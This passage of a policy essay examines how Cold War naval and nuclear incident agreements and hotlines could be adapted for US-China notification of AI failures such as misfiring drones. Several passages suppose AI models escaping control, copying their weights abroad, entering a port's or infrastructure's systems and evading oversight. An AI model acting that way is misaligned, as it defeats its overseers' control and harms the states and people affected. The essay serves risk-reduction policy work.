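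The way the officers treated secrets may be part of the explanation. Before the first review, in Washington in 1973, Vice Admiral "Blackie" Weinel told the American delegation to "take no interest whatsoever in any kinds of secrets." When the Soviet delegation's suitcases went missing on the way, Weinel told Admiral Alekseyev that the Americans hadn't finished searching them. Alekseyev had presumably expected a search, and he spent the rest of the visit telling people how honest Weinel was.

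The agreement outlived the Soviet Union. Eleven other NATO members have signed similar ones with Moscow, according to the European Leadership Network's *Bilateral military agreements between NATO member states and the Soviet Union*. In 2016 a Russian fighter did a barrel roll around an American reconnaissance plane, and Russian jets buzzed a destroyer. Winkler described these at the time as rare lapses. The American and Russian navies still met in Moscow that June and in Newport, Rhode Island, in July 2017. They discussed matters such as intercepts by Russian aircraft, according to the U.S. European Command's *US Navy Statement on INCSEA* and a later Department of Defense statement. The war in Ukraine has put the agreement under greater strain, although Winkler argues that its negotiators had such times in mind.

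### Lasers and jammed networks

In 1987 Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, suggested a similar agreement for encounters on land and in territorial waters. A joint working group met six times and produced the Dangerous Military Activities agreement, which came into force in 1990. *Reducing the Risk of Dangerous Military Activities*, a Stanford University paper, notes that military officers headed the negotiations for the first time.

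The agreement is closer to the problem of AI because two of the four activities it covers involve technology that crews may not be able to see. The text published by the United Nations, *Agreement on the prevention of dangerous military activities* (1990), defines a laser as any source of certain kinds of "intense, coherent, highly directional" radiation. This definition covers rangefinders as well as weapons, so neither side had to say which lasers it owned. The parties must prevent only those uses that could hurt the other side's people or damage its equipment. The agreement sets no limit on laser power. Such a limit would have started an argument like the one over the yield of nuclear tests.

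A crew that intends to use a laser in a way that could cause harm must try to warn the other side. A crew that believes the other side is already doing so must immediately try to make contact and ask it to stop. The accused crew then investigates, without any inspection by the other side, and must switch the laser off if it could cause harm.

The procedure is looser for interference with command networks, meaning anything that hampers the signals by which a force controls its people and equipment. Forces that detect harmful interference "may inform" the other side but don't have to. If the other side finds that it is the cause, it must quickly stop the interference. The text doesn't explain why notification is optional, but an obvious reason is that a commander who complains of jamming reveals that it works.

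This procedure would suit the two swarms of uncrewed boats that start shooting after one jams the other, because either government could ask the other to check its boats without seeing their orders. The definitions of ships and aircraft in the 1989 text don't mention a crew, so they could cover drones as well. But the procedure assumes that one person has time to call and another has time to investigate, and the swarms needed only half a minute. It also relies on the accused government to tell the truth. A government has little reason to lie about accidental jamming, but if it jammed its rival on purpose, it will report that it found no fault with its equipment.

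### China's objection

The United States and China signed the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement in 1998, and it has since served as a model for a proposed US–China dialogue on AI. According to a U.S. Naval Institute article, the American delegation avoided the words "incidents at sea" because they recalled the Cold War. The 1998 agreement borrowed parts of the Incidents at Sea agreement, including a yearly meeting whose details stay private, but left out its signalling code.

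The 1998 Military Maritime Consultative Agreement between the United States and China didn't prevent the collision of an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter near Hainan in 2001, which killed the Chinese pilot. After Chinese vessels confronted an American surveillance ship in the South China Sea in March 2009, FAS's *Incidents at Sea* (2009) described the agreement as "evidently inadequate" and expressed hope for one like the 1972 US-Soviet agreement.

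China had less reason than the Soviets to want a closer copy of the 1972 agreement. In 1972 the American and Soviet navies were following each other around the world, so rules on how to spy safely were useful to both. Off the Chinese coast, the Americans do nearly all the watching, and China disputes that foreign forces have a right to collect intelligence within 200 nautical miles of its shore. From China's point of view, a rule about how close a surveillance ship may come concedes that the ship may be there. It also reduces the risk of a collision, which is one of the few things that might persuade the Americans to stay away.

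Pedrozo (2012), a retired US Navy lawyer who worked at the Pentagon during the 1998 negotiations, opposed a closer copy of the Incidents at Sea agreement. In *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement*, he argues that the law of the sea does not treat intelligence collection as a use of force, that China has a record of broken promises, and that the collision regulations and other arrangements already provide the necessary rules. He also feared that such an agreement would make the Chinese navy look equal to the American one and help it win a larger share of China's military budget. That last worry now looks misplaced, since the Chinese navy became the world's largest by number of ships without such an agreement. His point about existing rules is stronger, because more rules won't change much if captains already know how to avoid a collision and choose not to.

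The two governments tried again in 2014 with voluntary rules of behaviour for meetings at sea, and added rules for aircraft the next year. Also in 2014, they and other Pacific countries agreed on a Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea, which sets out safe speeds and distances and the language that ships should use. Marine Link reported that in 2015 American officials credited these arrangements with the absence of further incidents as severe as those of 2013 and 2014. A year or so without a serious incident is weak evidence that they worked. In 2018 a Chinese destroyer passed within about 45 yards of the USS Decatur near a reef that China claims.

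Eurasia Review's *Time For A US-China Incidents At Sea Agreement?*, written after that encounter, suggests using the yearly assessment of incidents to discuss what "due regard" and "peaceful purposes" mean in the law of the sea. It concedes that even a binding agreement would not remove the causes of the rivalry. The 1989 text handled a similar dispute by stating that it did not affect navigation rights. Such a disclaimer lets a government accept a safety rule without accepting its rival's view of the law, but it doesn't address the Chinese complaint that making surveillance safer leads to more of it.

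An AI agreement could face the same objection. Suppose negotiators proposed that an AI agent must identify itself whenever it enters another government's computers. The rule would make these intrusions less alarming but would also imply that they were acceptable, so the state that experienced most of them would probably refuse.

### An agreement for autonomous craft

In a 2021 report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed an International Autonomous Incidents Agreement modelled on the 1972 Incidents at Sea agreement. It would apply to autonomous military systems, mainly in the air and at sea. Governments could share information about deploying these systems in disputed areas and consult each other after an accident. The aim was to prevent accidental escalation and make it clearer how far a person had intended a machine's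 actions.

The word "autonomous" is a weak point in the proposal, because nobody can tell from another ship whether a person is steering a drone. If the rules applied only to autonomous craft, the owner would have to say which of its craft were autonomous and when, which would reveal both capability and doctrine. Rules for all uncrewed craft would avoid this disclosure. Sharing deployment plans would also reveal where a navy means to patrol, whereas the 1972 agreement calls only for a warning about dangerous areas.

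A more basic objection is that the 1972 agreement depends on human commanders. It works because governments instruct them, and Ross notes that it relies on their self-control. A captain can interpret "caution and prudence", but for a drone that steers itself, somebody has to turn the phrase into software, which will usually need a set distance at which to turn away. The rival could then find out that distance by sending boats closer and closer until the drone turned.

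The old Soviet proposal for a fixed distance therefore looks better for drones than it did for captains. If both navies programmed the same published distance, a rival that probed their drones would learn nothing new. The Americans would still have to give up some close surveillance, and a fishing boat could push a drone out of a strait just by steering towards it. The negotiators could let a drone hold its course when another vessel approaches it on purpose, but that exception would again require judging intentions.

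Pedrozo's argument about existing rules applies here too. Governments could declare that the collision regulations and the 2014 rules cover their uncrewed craft, and hold the owners responsible for following them. This would be quicker than a new agreement and would reveal almost nothing. But it would not settle what a drone may do when another drone jams it, a problem captains did not face in 1972.

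### Four conditions

The 1972 agreement had advantages that an AI agreement might lack. The navies could see each other's behaviour, they already had a rulebook, their officers shared a profession, and minor incidents happened often enough for them to learn from. The AI failures discussed so far differ in how many of these conditions they meet.

| Condition | Warships in 1972 | Patrol drone | False intelligence report | Escaped model |
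|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible behaviour | Yes | Yes, except who approved a shot | No | Seldom |
| Existing rulebook | Collision regulations | Collision regulations, with gaps | Each agency's own | No shared one |
| Shared profession | Naval officers | Naval officers | Intelligence officers, who deceive each other for a living | Engineers at competing companies |
| Frequent minor incidents | Yes | Likely as fleets grow | Perhaps, but secret | Break-ins, but no disclosed escape |

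Visibility matters most, because without it the yearly review would have had only each side's word to discuss. A crew can film a drone that cuts across its bow. The nearest equivalent for software is what an AI agent does on the victim's own computers, where the victim may have a record of it. A government could use that record to support a complaint about an intrusion, but unlike a video of a swinging gun, the record might reveal to the intruder what the victim can detect. It might also fail to show whose agent it was, whereas a ship can be identified by its flag.

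Mariners had built up their collision regulations over more than a century, and nothing comparable exists for frontier models. The American definition of a control incident is voluntary, and China has its own framework. An agreement on escaped models would have to supply the kind of basic rules that already existed when Article 2 was written. Even for drones, the collision regulations need clarifying. They require every vessel to keep a lookout "by sight and hearing", and somebody has to decide what that means for an uncrewed boat with cameras.

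The officers who attended the yearly reviews shared a profession, and they also commanded the ships or worked for people who did, so a complaint could become an order within weeks. The Chinese and Western scientists who drew up red lines in Beijing in 2024 also share a profession, but none of them can order an army or a company to stop. In the United States, the people who understand the frontier models mostly work for private firms and would need their employers' permission to talk to a foreign competitor. Officials meeting alone might not understand the failure, and engineers meeting alone could not give orders. For drones, the navies can send the same kind of people as before.

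Small incidents let the navies practice complaining while little was at stake, and let each side build the kind of reputation that Fearon thought might make statements believable even with nothing to back them up. AI companies disclosed many small incidents in 2026, but the victims were mostly other companies, and no American or Chinese official had to explain one to the other side. The near-boarding of the Chinese ship involved both countries, but it became public only because four people talked to CNN. If the two governments want practice, it would most likely come from encounters between uncrewed craft. They could discuss these at the yearly meeting that the 1998 agreement provides for, starting with a case in which nobody was hurt and both sides have the video.

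## Hotlines and the duty to report an incident

The yearly naval reviews dealt with past incidents. If a drone has just fired on a foreign ship, the two governments need to communicate within minutes, so many proposals for managing AI failures include a hotline. Officials also have to know when to use it. A *notification trigger* is the agreed description of an event that one party is obliged or invited to report to the other. If the trigger is too narrow, governments will stay silent about dangerous events, and if it requires too much detail, each report will give away secrets. The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to open a channel for AI incidents, but its alert thresholds were still unclear in mid-November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

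### The hotline of 1963 and the agreement of 1971

Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963 because diplomatic messages had traveled too slowly during the Cuban missile crisis. The Soviet ambassador had relied on a telegraph messenger, and later recalled praying that the messenger wouldn't stop on the way to chat with a girl. Ruhl (2024) retells this story in *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline* and notes that leaders used the hotline during the Six-Day War and other crises, though its effect is hard to assess because most such messages are classified. The link carried text instead of speech, which gave leaders time to read and think. The 1963 memorandum reserved it for emergencies and let each leader decide what counted as one.

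The two governments agreed on more specific triggers in 1971. During the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, one working group discussed what the governments should tell each other after a nuclear incident, while another worked on improving the hotline. The resulting agreement on incidents, the *Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War* (U.S. Department of State, 1971), has only nine articles.

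Under Article 1, each party promises to maintain and improve its precautions against accidental or unauthorised use of its nuclear weapons "as it deems necessary". Each government judges its own precautions, so neither has to describe its locks, codes or chain of command. Read literally, the article requires nothing of a government that thinks its precautions are good enough. The promise is still believable because every government wants to control its own nuclear weapons, whatever its rival does.

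The main duty is in Article 2, which requires the parties to notify each other immediately of an "accidental, unauthorized or any other unexplained incident" involving a possible nuclear detonation, if the incident could create a risk of nuclear war. The party that owns the weapon must also make every effort to render it harmless or destroy it.

This wording creates a duty to report without exposing the safeguards. Since "unexplained" incidents count, the caller need not say, or even know, whether a lock failed or an officer mutinied. A report under Article 2 may suggest that some safeguard failed, but it doesn't tell the other side which one or how. The word "possible" means the caller shouldn't wait for proof. The caller also has to judge whether the incident could lead to war, which leaves room not to report some domestic accidents. In 1961, for example, an American bomber broke up over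 North Carolina and dropped two hydrogen bombs. If the agreement had existed then, Washington could have argued that nobody in Moscow would mistake this for an attack.

Article 3 covers more sensitive information. It requires a party to report when its missile warning systems detect unidentified objects or show signs of interference. A rival can learn from such a report something about what the radars can detect and what they can't identify. The article applies only if the event could create a risk of nuclear war, so a government has to reveal this only when silence might be more dangerous.

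The remaining duties are less demanding. Article 4 requires advance notice of missile launches that will go beyond a party's own territory in the direction of the other party. Under Article 5, a party "may" inform the other or ask it for information about other unexplained nuclear incidents, so a government can ask about an incident without accusing anyone. Article 6 requires the parties to use mainly the hotline for urgent messages.

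Negotiators could easily reuse the words "accidental, unauthorised or unexplained" for AI. A state whose drone had fired on a ship could then report the shot before finding out whether the drone had malfunctioned, been hacked or followed a badly written standing order. The rest of the trigger is harder to adapt. A nuclear detonation is rare and unmistakable, and no AI failure is comparable. Requiring a risk of nuclear war would also exclude most failures that governments might want to hear about, including a model that had copied itself abroad but so far done nothing else.

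Another nuclear agreement has a lower threshold. When a reactor exploded at Chernobyl in April 1986, the Soviet Union said nothing publicly for two days, until Swedish monitors had detected the radiation. The Los Angeles Times (1986) reported that September that the convention that followed requires a state to give notice "forthwith" of a major release of radiation, but only if the contamination is likely to cross a border and matters for another country's safety. The state giving notice can insist that other governments keep the information confidential. For AI, a trigger based on effects in another country would protect secrets fairly well, because the affected country may notice the damage anyway. However, a warning about an escaped model would then come only after the model had reached that country, when an earlier warning would have been more useful.

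### Messages on a form

In 1987 the superpowers agreed to set up Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers in Washington and Moscow. Senators Sam Nunn and John Warner had pressed for the idea. Warner had earlier signed the Incidents at Sea agreement. The centres opened in April 1988, linked by satellite fax. The Bureau of Arms Control, Verification and Compliance's *Agreement on the Establishment of Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers* (1987) explains that they supplement the hotline, which is for heads of government, and have no role in managing crises. The centres first exchanged notices of missile launches under the 1971 and 1972 agreements, and later treaties added many more messages.

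The parties have to agree on the scope and format of these messages, which stay confidential unless the parties decide otherwise. A fixed format limits what a government reveals, because officials answer only the questions on the form. Under a 1988 agreement, for example, a launch notice states the planned date, the launch area and the area of impact, but not what the missile is meant to test. Sending messages regularly also keeps staff in practice and means that a new message doesn't cause alarm. Either side may send extra messages as a sign of good will.

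A state can easily report a missile launch on a form because it plans the launch and knows the details in advance. After an AI accident, it may know only that something has gone wrong, so a useful form would have to accept "unknown" as an answer, as the 1971 agreement does by covering unexplained incidents.

### Calls that came late or never

India and Pakistan had a hotline and notification agreements when India accidentally fired a cruise missile into Pakistan on 9 March 2022. The missile was unarmed and killed nobody. Pakistan's military announced the landing on 10 March, and India publicly acknowledged the accident on 11 March, blaming a technical malfunction during routine maintenance. Pakistan complained that India had not informed it immediately. India later dismissed three air force officers for not following procedures.

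The existing agreements didn't clearly require India to report this accident. In 2005 the two countries had agreed to announce ballistic missile tests, and in 2007 to report accidents involving nuclear weapons. Read strictly, neither agreement covered an unarmed cruise missile launched by mistake. India could have called anyway, and it might not have called even if a rule had explicitly required it. But an officer who has just fired a missile by accident is more likely to report it quickly if a rule plainly requires a call.

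Washington and Beijing have several links, including a telephone line for their presidents, established in 1998, and the Defense Telephone Link for their militaries, established in 2008. Karson Elmgren and Clarissa Koh, of the think tank IAPS, say that American calls on the presidential line went unanswered after the United States bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, and again after the Hainan collision in 2001. Freeman and McFarland (2026) differ slightly, writing in *Seatbelts for Speeders* that President Jiang Zemin refused President Clinton's call for several days in 1999, and that China's foreign ministry took 12 hours to answer a call from the American ambassador in 2001. The two accounts of 2001 may refer to different calls.

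The military line has had similar trouble. When Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan in 2022, the US defense secretary and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff couldn't reach their Chinese counterparts. China didn't formally suspend the line, but it cancelled several related military talks, which, according to Elmgren and Koh, made the line effectively unusable. In February 2023 China refused a call from the defense secretary after the US shot down a Chinese balloon over the Atlantic. Elmgren and Koh also report that a call on this line requires 48 hours' notice. That is too slow to prevent a fight between two swarms of boats that start shooting at each other within half a minute, or even to explain the fight before one side retaliates.

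A 2016 incident is closer to the problem of drones. A Chinese vessel seized an American uncrewed underwater craft. The vessel's crew acknowledged American radio messages asking for the craft back, then ignored them. According to Freeman and McFarland, nobody seems to have used the defence hotline.

### What a call means to each side

American officials tend to treat a hotline call as urgent and expect a quick answer, partly because of their experience with the Soviet Union. Freeman and McFarland argue that Chinese leaders see hotlines as "seatbelts for speeders", which encourage the Americans to take risks near China by making those risks less dangerous. China objects to an agreement modeled more closely on the Incidents at Sea agreement for the same reason. Chinese strategists also write about crises as chances to show resolve and gain leverage, and a reassuring call could waste such a chance.

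Beijing may also stay silent for the simpler reason that its top leaders haven't yet agreed on a response, which can take days. Until they do, nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk to Washington, and a junior official who spoke to the Americans sooner could face charges of foreign influence. When a call goes unanswered, American officials can't tell whether China is sending a signal or still deciding how to respond.

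China did welcome a call in late 2020, when its military feared that President Trump might stage an attack before the US election. General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, used the defence line to reassure his Chinese counterpart. Retired officers and scholars had helped by passing on China's fears through *Track II dialogue*, talks between experts who do not speak for their governments. In the balloon incident, by contrast, China's defence ministry said the United States had "not created the proper atmosphere" for a conversation. RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, suggests that a quick call could have prevented an unnecessary crisis. That seems optimistic, because the Americans asked for the call after shooting down the balloon.

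In 2020 the Americans were offering reassurance about their own intentions, while in 2023 they wanted to discuss something they had done to a Chinese craft. An American notice of an AI failure, such as a drone malfunction, would be more like the 2020 call, so China might be willing to receive it. But most of the historical cases involve Americans trying to reach Beijing, so they are poor evidence of whether Beijing would call about a failure of its own.

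Freeman and McFarland support Ruhl's idea of a text-based hotline on which the recipient can acknowledge a message without formally replying. A junior official could then confirm that a warning had arrived without committing China to anything. Washington would know that someone had read the warning, though not what China intended to do.

Even an imperfect hotline may be worth having. The International Crisis Group credits the two hotlines and regular defence talks with contributing to stability, and notes that the two sides have had no major incident since 2001. This is weak evidence, because both governments had other reasons to avoid an incident. The group also finds that the two sides have unequal interests in reducing risk, which will make the hotlines hard to improve.

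### Proposals for AI incidents

Ruhl proposed in 2024 that the United States and China either open a hotline for AI incidents or agree to discuss them on the lines they already have. The proposal covers military and civilian systems. In one of Ruhl's scenarios, an American craft loses contact with its swarm in the South China Sea, and the United States wants to tell the Chinese military that whatever the craft is doing is unintended. In another, China learns that a private laboratory's AI in a third country is accumulating resources on the stock markets and trying to get into systems connected to critical infrastructure. The two countries may have only minutes to coordinate a response.

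The call about the swarm would reveal little beyond what Chinese sailors could see. The call about the laboratory would be much harder to make, because China would have to admit it knew what was happening inside a foreign company.

Ruhl also suggests an "AI Incidents Measures Agreement" modelled on the 1971 agreement. Besides accidents, it could require notice of large training runs and of new military systems that use AI, just as the 1971 agreement requires notice of missile launches. This part of the proposal would require states to give up much more secrecy. Announcing a missile launch towards another country reveals little, because that country's satellites and radars can detect the missile anyway. A training run is mostly invisible from outside, so announcing one would reveal a capability even though nothing had failed.

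Elmgren and Koh propose a narrower channel, which they describe as voluntary and limited to communication. They prefer the word "notification" to "reporting" because "reporting" sounds like regulation. Their three-tier plan borrows distinctions from the Frontier Model Forum (2026), an industry body, which separates ongoing, often informal exchanges of information from formal reports of particular incidents. Officials would use the channel for routine technical exchanges so that it works when they need it. They wouldn't use it to assign blame or exchange intelligence.

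Elmgren and Koh want civilian agencies to run the channel, because military ones are more likely to stop talking during a political dispute. For the United States, they suggest the State Department with help from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which has agreements with the main laboratories to test models before release. For China, the foreign ministry could work with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the main AI regulator. This would connect diplomats who can speak for their government with engineers who can understand the failure.

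Godek and Elmgren's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* (IAPS, September 2026) develops the idea further by proposing a standing body modelled on the 1998 maritime agreement, with regular meetings and a narrow agenda. The body would write shared definitions, exchange information routinely, set notification procedures and review incidents. A coordinating group would oversee subgroups that included technical officials, cybersecurity specialists and industry representatives.

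For military AI "in the physical world", Godek and Elmgren would adapt the existing defence channels, including the Defense Telephone Link. The two states would therefore discuss the patrol drone over the defence line, which China has left dormant, and an escaped model over a new civilian line. It makes sense for naval officers to discuss drones, but the defence line would need fixing first, starting with the requirement for 48 hours' notice.

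After the governments agreed on a notification mechanism, IAPS published a memo that recommends a standard text template for serious incidents. The memo also describes whom each side should notify and gives examples of when to use the channel. A template would make the channel more like the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centres of 1987.

### Eight criteria for raising the alarm

These proposals still need a way to decide which events justify an alert. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) offer a detailed one in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*. They looked at rules for reporting incidents in public health, finance, cybersecurity and nuclear safety, and turned 27 possible factors into eight criteria. Officials apply the criteria in sequence and reach one of three results: "escalate" if countries need to coordinate a response, "alert" if they should share information or offer support, and "discard"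 if no international response is necessary.

The team deliberately left out intent. Officials can rarely establish intent in the first hours after an incident, and the World Health Organization's rules require notice of a dangerous outbreak whether it is natural or deliberate. The team also left out how autonomous the system is. Both omissions would suit rivals because a government could classify an event without disclosing its orders or what its machines can do on their own.

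A hypothetical incident shows how the criteria work. An American company is testing an AI agent that looks for weaknesses in software. Because of a wrong network setting, the agent reaches the internet and enters the computers of a container port in Ningbo. The cranes stop for five hours. Nobody is hurt, the agent's weights stay where they are, and the company can still switch it off.

| Criterion | Answer for the port | Who could answer |
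|---|---|---|
| 1. Did AI help to cause the event? | Yes | The company, from its logs |
| 2. Is the event excluded, for example as military? | No | Both governments |
| 3. Did AI assist with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threat, did weights leave, or did the developer lose control? | No | The company |
| 4. Does the event share a cause with earlier ones? | Yes, the same setting let an agent into a shipping firm a month ago | The company |
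| 5. What harm occurred, and was it at least level 4 on a five-level scale? | Economic loss, level 3 even with the earlier case | The port and the shipping firm |
| 6. Does containing it require several countries? | Yes, the company must stop the agent and the port must check its machines | Both together |
| 7. Did permanent damage in one country affect others? | No, the port restored its files | The port |
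| 8. Did it narrowly avoid something worse that could happen elsewhere? | Yes, the agent had reached the controls of a chemical tank | The port |

The result is an alert because the harm is too small for "escalate", but the event crossed a border and could have been much worse. If the agent had copied its weights to another computer, criterion 3 would have required immediate escalation, even if the cranes had never stopped. Chinese officials might have no way of knowing whether the agent had copied its weights.

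The United States could send the alert and tell the port what to look for without sharing its detailed answers. But if China knew the criteria for the label "alert", it could still infer that the Americans thought the weights were safe.

Gomez and colleagues applied the criteria to ten real incidents and classified five as "escalate", two as "alert" and three as "discard". The criteria worked well for sudden, serious events in which AI clearly played a part, such as a spying campaign in which a group linked to the Chinese state used Anthropic's Claude. Harm that builds up gradually was harder to classify. For example, users of the chatbot Grok made about 6,700 sexualised images an hour of people who had not consented, and this qualified for escalation only after the team considered the images together.

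The team applied its own criteria and acknowledges that other assessors might reach different conclusions. The exercise is still useful because it exposed problems that are hard to see in a list of rules. In *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, Gomez and Machado (2026) recommend such rehearsals because they can reveal which thresholds are difficult to apply.

One of the discarded cases concerned AI systems that the Israeli military reportedly used to identify targets. It failed criterion 2 because the framework follows existing laws, which often exempt military uses. The patrol drone and the false intelligence report about the Chinese ship would presumably fail the same criterion, so an agreement between rivals meant to prevent war would have to drop the exemption.

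The other discarded case was an alleged plot to use the poison ricin, in which nobody had confirmed that AI played any part. The 1971 agreement, by contrast, makes an unexplained incident a reason to call. Asking for evidence of AI involvement is sensible in a slow investigation, but in a crisis it would be safer to give notice first and establish the cause later.

The results also show that the proposals disagree about which incidents to cover. Of the five incidents that Gomez and colleagues would escalate, three were hostile operations linked to China or Russia, and two were harms that accumulated across many users. Elmgren and Koh's channel would probably carry none of them, because it excludes clearly hostile acts by states and harms that build up slowly. It is meant for accidents that might start a crisis, which have been rarer so far. This narrow scope is reasonable for two rivals,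 because accusations of spying would soon fill a channel that allowed them.

### Private laboratories

A government can't report an incident it doesn't know about. In *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks*, an article for the Union of Concerned Scientists, Al-Sayed (2026) points out that the centres of 1987 carried notices about governments' own actions. A state that launched a missile knew about the launch. But private companies own the most advanced AI models, and some of the break-ins of 2026 became known only because the companies reported them. Al-Sayed concludes that a similar centre for AI would be pointless unless governments also regulated the companies and held them to account.

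American rules leave large gaps. California's SB 53 gives a developer 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if the incident puts somebody in imminent danger of death or serious injury. An executive order of June 2026 began to set up a classified process for evaluating models, but Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes the process as voluntary and incomplete. It adds that no single American institution is clearly responsible for model evaluation or for diplomacy with China on reducing risk, and that China has a similar problem. OpenAI took 84 days to tell Australia about its agent's visit to the Medicare service.

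Some incidents go unreported at each step. Suppose, with made-up figures, that 100 serious incidents occur. Developers notice 70 of them within a day and tell their government about half of those, which makes 35. Officials recognise that 28 of the 35 meet the trigger and notify the rival in time. The rival hears nothing about the other 72. If it assumes that the government knows everything its companies know, it may take the silence for concealment.

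Gomez and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for a different reason. They see a case for compulsory reporting because developers, who usually see a danger first, have the least incentive to report it, and the people harmed often can't tell where the harm came from.

Elmgren and Koh accept that domestic reporting is underdeveloped in both countries, but they would open the channel anyway because setting it up will take time and the risks are growing quickly. A channel could also be useful before the reporting rules are complete. If officials in Ningbo found an unknown agent in the port's computers, they could ask Washington whether it was American, much as Article 5 of the 1971 agreement allows. Washington could then call the few companies that might own it. Al-Sayed's objection is also weaker for military systems, since a navy doesn't depend on a private company to learn that its drone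 has fired.

But the two governments shouldn't promise more than they can deliver. If they promised to report every serious incident, each would unknowingly break the promise whenever it failed to learn of one. They could instead promise to report the incidents they know about, and say publicly that their knowledge is incomplete. A government might then prefer not to know about incidents it would have to report, which is another reason to require companies to report incidents to their governments.

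### False explanations and revealed sensors

A state could attack on purpose and then report an accident. Even a partly honest explanation may not be believed if the state has something to hide. In 2023 China said its balloon was a civilian craft that the wind had blown off course. The United States called it a spy balloon, though some officials later accepted that winds had probably carried it off its intended path. After India's accidental missile launch in 2022, Pakistan said an internal inquiry was not enough and asked for a joint investigation.

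The 1971 agreement offers a partial answer, since it requires the weapon's owner to try to render it harmless or destroy it, as well as report the incident. The owner of a drone that has fired on a ship could likewise recall it and ground every drone of the same type for a week. The other navy might be able to see that the drones had gone. An attacker would be reluctant to ground its drones just after an attack, so doing so would be a costly signal in Fearon's sense. The signal would be less convincing if the attack had already achieved its purpose.

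A report also need not excuse the incident. The owner could remain responsible for the damage, and the victim would keep any right it had to respond. This would make false reports less attractive. It might discourage honest ones too, but the owner of a drone that has visibly fired on a ship has little to gain by keeping quiet.

The last objection is that a report reveals what a government can detect and how quickly. This problem is small for a drone, because everyone expects a navy to know when its own weapon has fired, but much greater for an escaped model.

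The two governments could reduce this leak by exchanging a message at noon every day. Each side would report what had happened, where, whether it was continuing and what the other side should do to protect itself, but not how or when anyone had found out. On most days each side would write "no notification", which would not mean that nothing had happened. They would still have to report visible acts of force immediately. They would also have to report an escaped model immediately if it was already doing damage abroad, even though the timing would reveal something about the sender's monitoring. A report about a model that seemed dormant could wait until noon, but if the model became active at ten, the delay that protected the sender's secret would have left the other country without a warning.

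## What multilateral AI statements define

A government that warns a rival about an AI failure needs terms the rival already understands. Since 2023, larger groups of states have agreed on some of these terms in texts from AI summits, military AI conferences and the United Nations. Two rivals could borrow wording from these texts if it names something an AI system might do and if an outsider could tell when a government had broken its commitment.

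### The AI summits

The United States, China, 26 other countries and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration in Britain in November 2023. The declaration warns that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm, and it attributes part of the danger to "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". That phrase covers a model that ignores an order to stop, but it might also cover one that misreads a harmless request. The signatories promised only to study the risks and cooperate on them, so none of them would be in breach if a model escaped human control.

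Ministers from 27 countries and the EU were much more specific in Seoul in May 2024. They warned about models that could evade human oversight, including through "autonomous replication and adaptation conducted without explicit human approval or permission". This is close to self-exfiltration and resembles the red line that Chinese and Western scientists had drawn in Beijing two months earlier. China took part in the Seoul meeting but did not sign. That is weak evidence that the Chinese government disliked the wording, since some leading Chinese scientists had just endorsed something similar. The ministers did not specify how capable a model must be before the risk becomes severe.

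About 60 countries, including China, signed the statement from the February 2025 Paris summit. They called for AI to be safe, secure and trustworthy, but named no particular failure. The United States and Britain refused to sign. Britain objected that the text lacked practical clarity and avoided the harder questions about national security, so vague wording was part of the reason it did not sign.

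The New Delhi summit of February 2026 produced the broadest agreement, with more than 80 countries, including the United States and China. Its declaration is mostly about access to AI and economic growth, and it too names no failure. The summits' themes changed along with their participants, from "safety" at Bletchley to "action" in Paris and "impact" in New Delhi, so the later texts might have said less about danger even if the same 28 countries had written them all.

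### Switching off a military system

The United States launched its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023 and revised it that November. Nearly 60 states had endorsed it by late 2024, but China and Russia had not. The declaration covers decision support as well as weapons, and its measures are voluntary.

Under one of these measures, which concerns failures directly, states should have safeguards such as the ability to detect unintended consequences and to respond, for example by "disengaging or deactivating deployed systems", when those systems show "unintended behavior". This describes a failure without mentioning design, so it would apply equally to a swarm, an intelligence chatbot or a patrol drone. But it has the same weakness as a definition based on the commander's intent, because a rival can't check what the owner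 intended.

Like the scientists' red line on copying, the measure concerns an ability, which a rival cannot see. A navy complies if it has an off switch, even if it doesn't use it, and no one would notice if it had none. A promise to switch off a drone after it mistakenly fires on another party's ship would be easier to check, because the ship's crew could at least see whether the drone kept firing.

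Under another measure, states should train personnel to guard against automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. The American commanders who nearly boarded the Chinese ship made roughly this mistake, although they apparently didn't know that a machine had helped write the report. China could hardly have complained under the declaration, since it has not endorsed the text and the text provides no way to raise a complaint.

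The Netherlands and South Korea started a series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), but first China and then the United States stopped endorsing the resulting documents. In The Hague in 2023, about 60 states, including both rivals, endorsed a general call to keep humans responsible for decisions. In Seoul in 2024, 61 states backed a more detailed "Blueprint for Action", but China did not. In A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed a list of 20 principles, and neither the United States nor China signed.

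The American government changed between the second summit and the third, and the new one was rejecting much milder texts elsewhere, so detail may not be what drove the rivals away.

### Votes at the United Nations

General Assembly resolutions cover nearly every state but are not legally binding. In 2024 the First Committee, which handles disarmament, approved a draft resolution on military AI by 165 votes to 2, with North Korea and Russia against. The risks in the draft included miscalculation, escalation, an arms race and a lower threshold for conflict, according to the United Nations' *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain*. These are all possible outcomes between states, and the list doesn't specify what an AI system would have to do to cause them.

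A year later the United States switched sides, joining Burundi, Israel, North Korea and Russia in voting against a similar resolution (Arms Control Association, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*). The resolution still passed the full Assembly by 167 votes to 5, according to the United Nations. Its main practical result was a three-day exchange of views in Geneva in June 2026. Klare (2026), in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*, describes it as the first such gathering under UN auspices.

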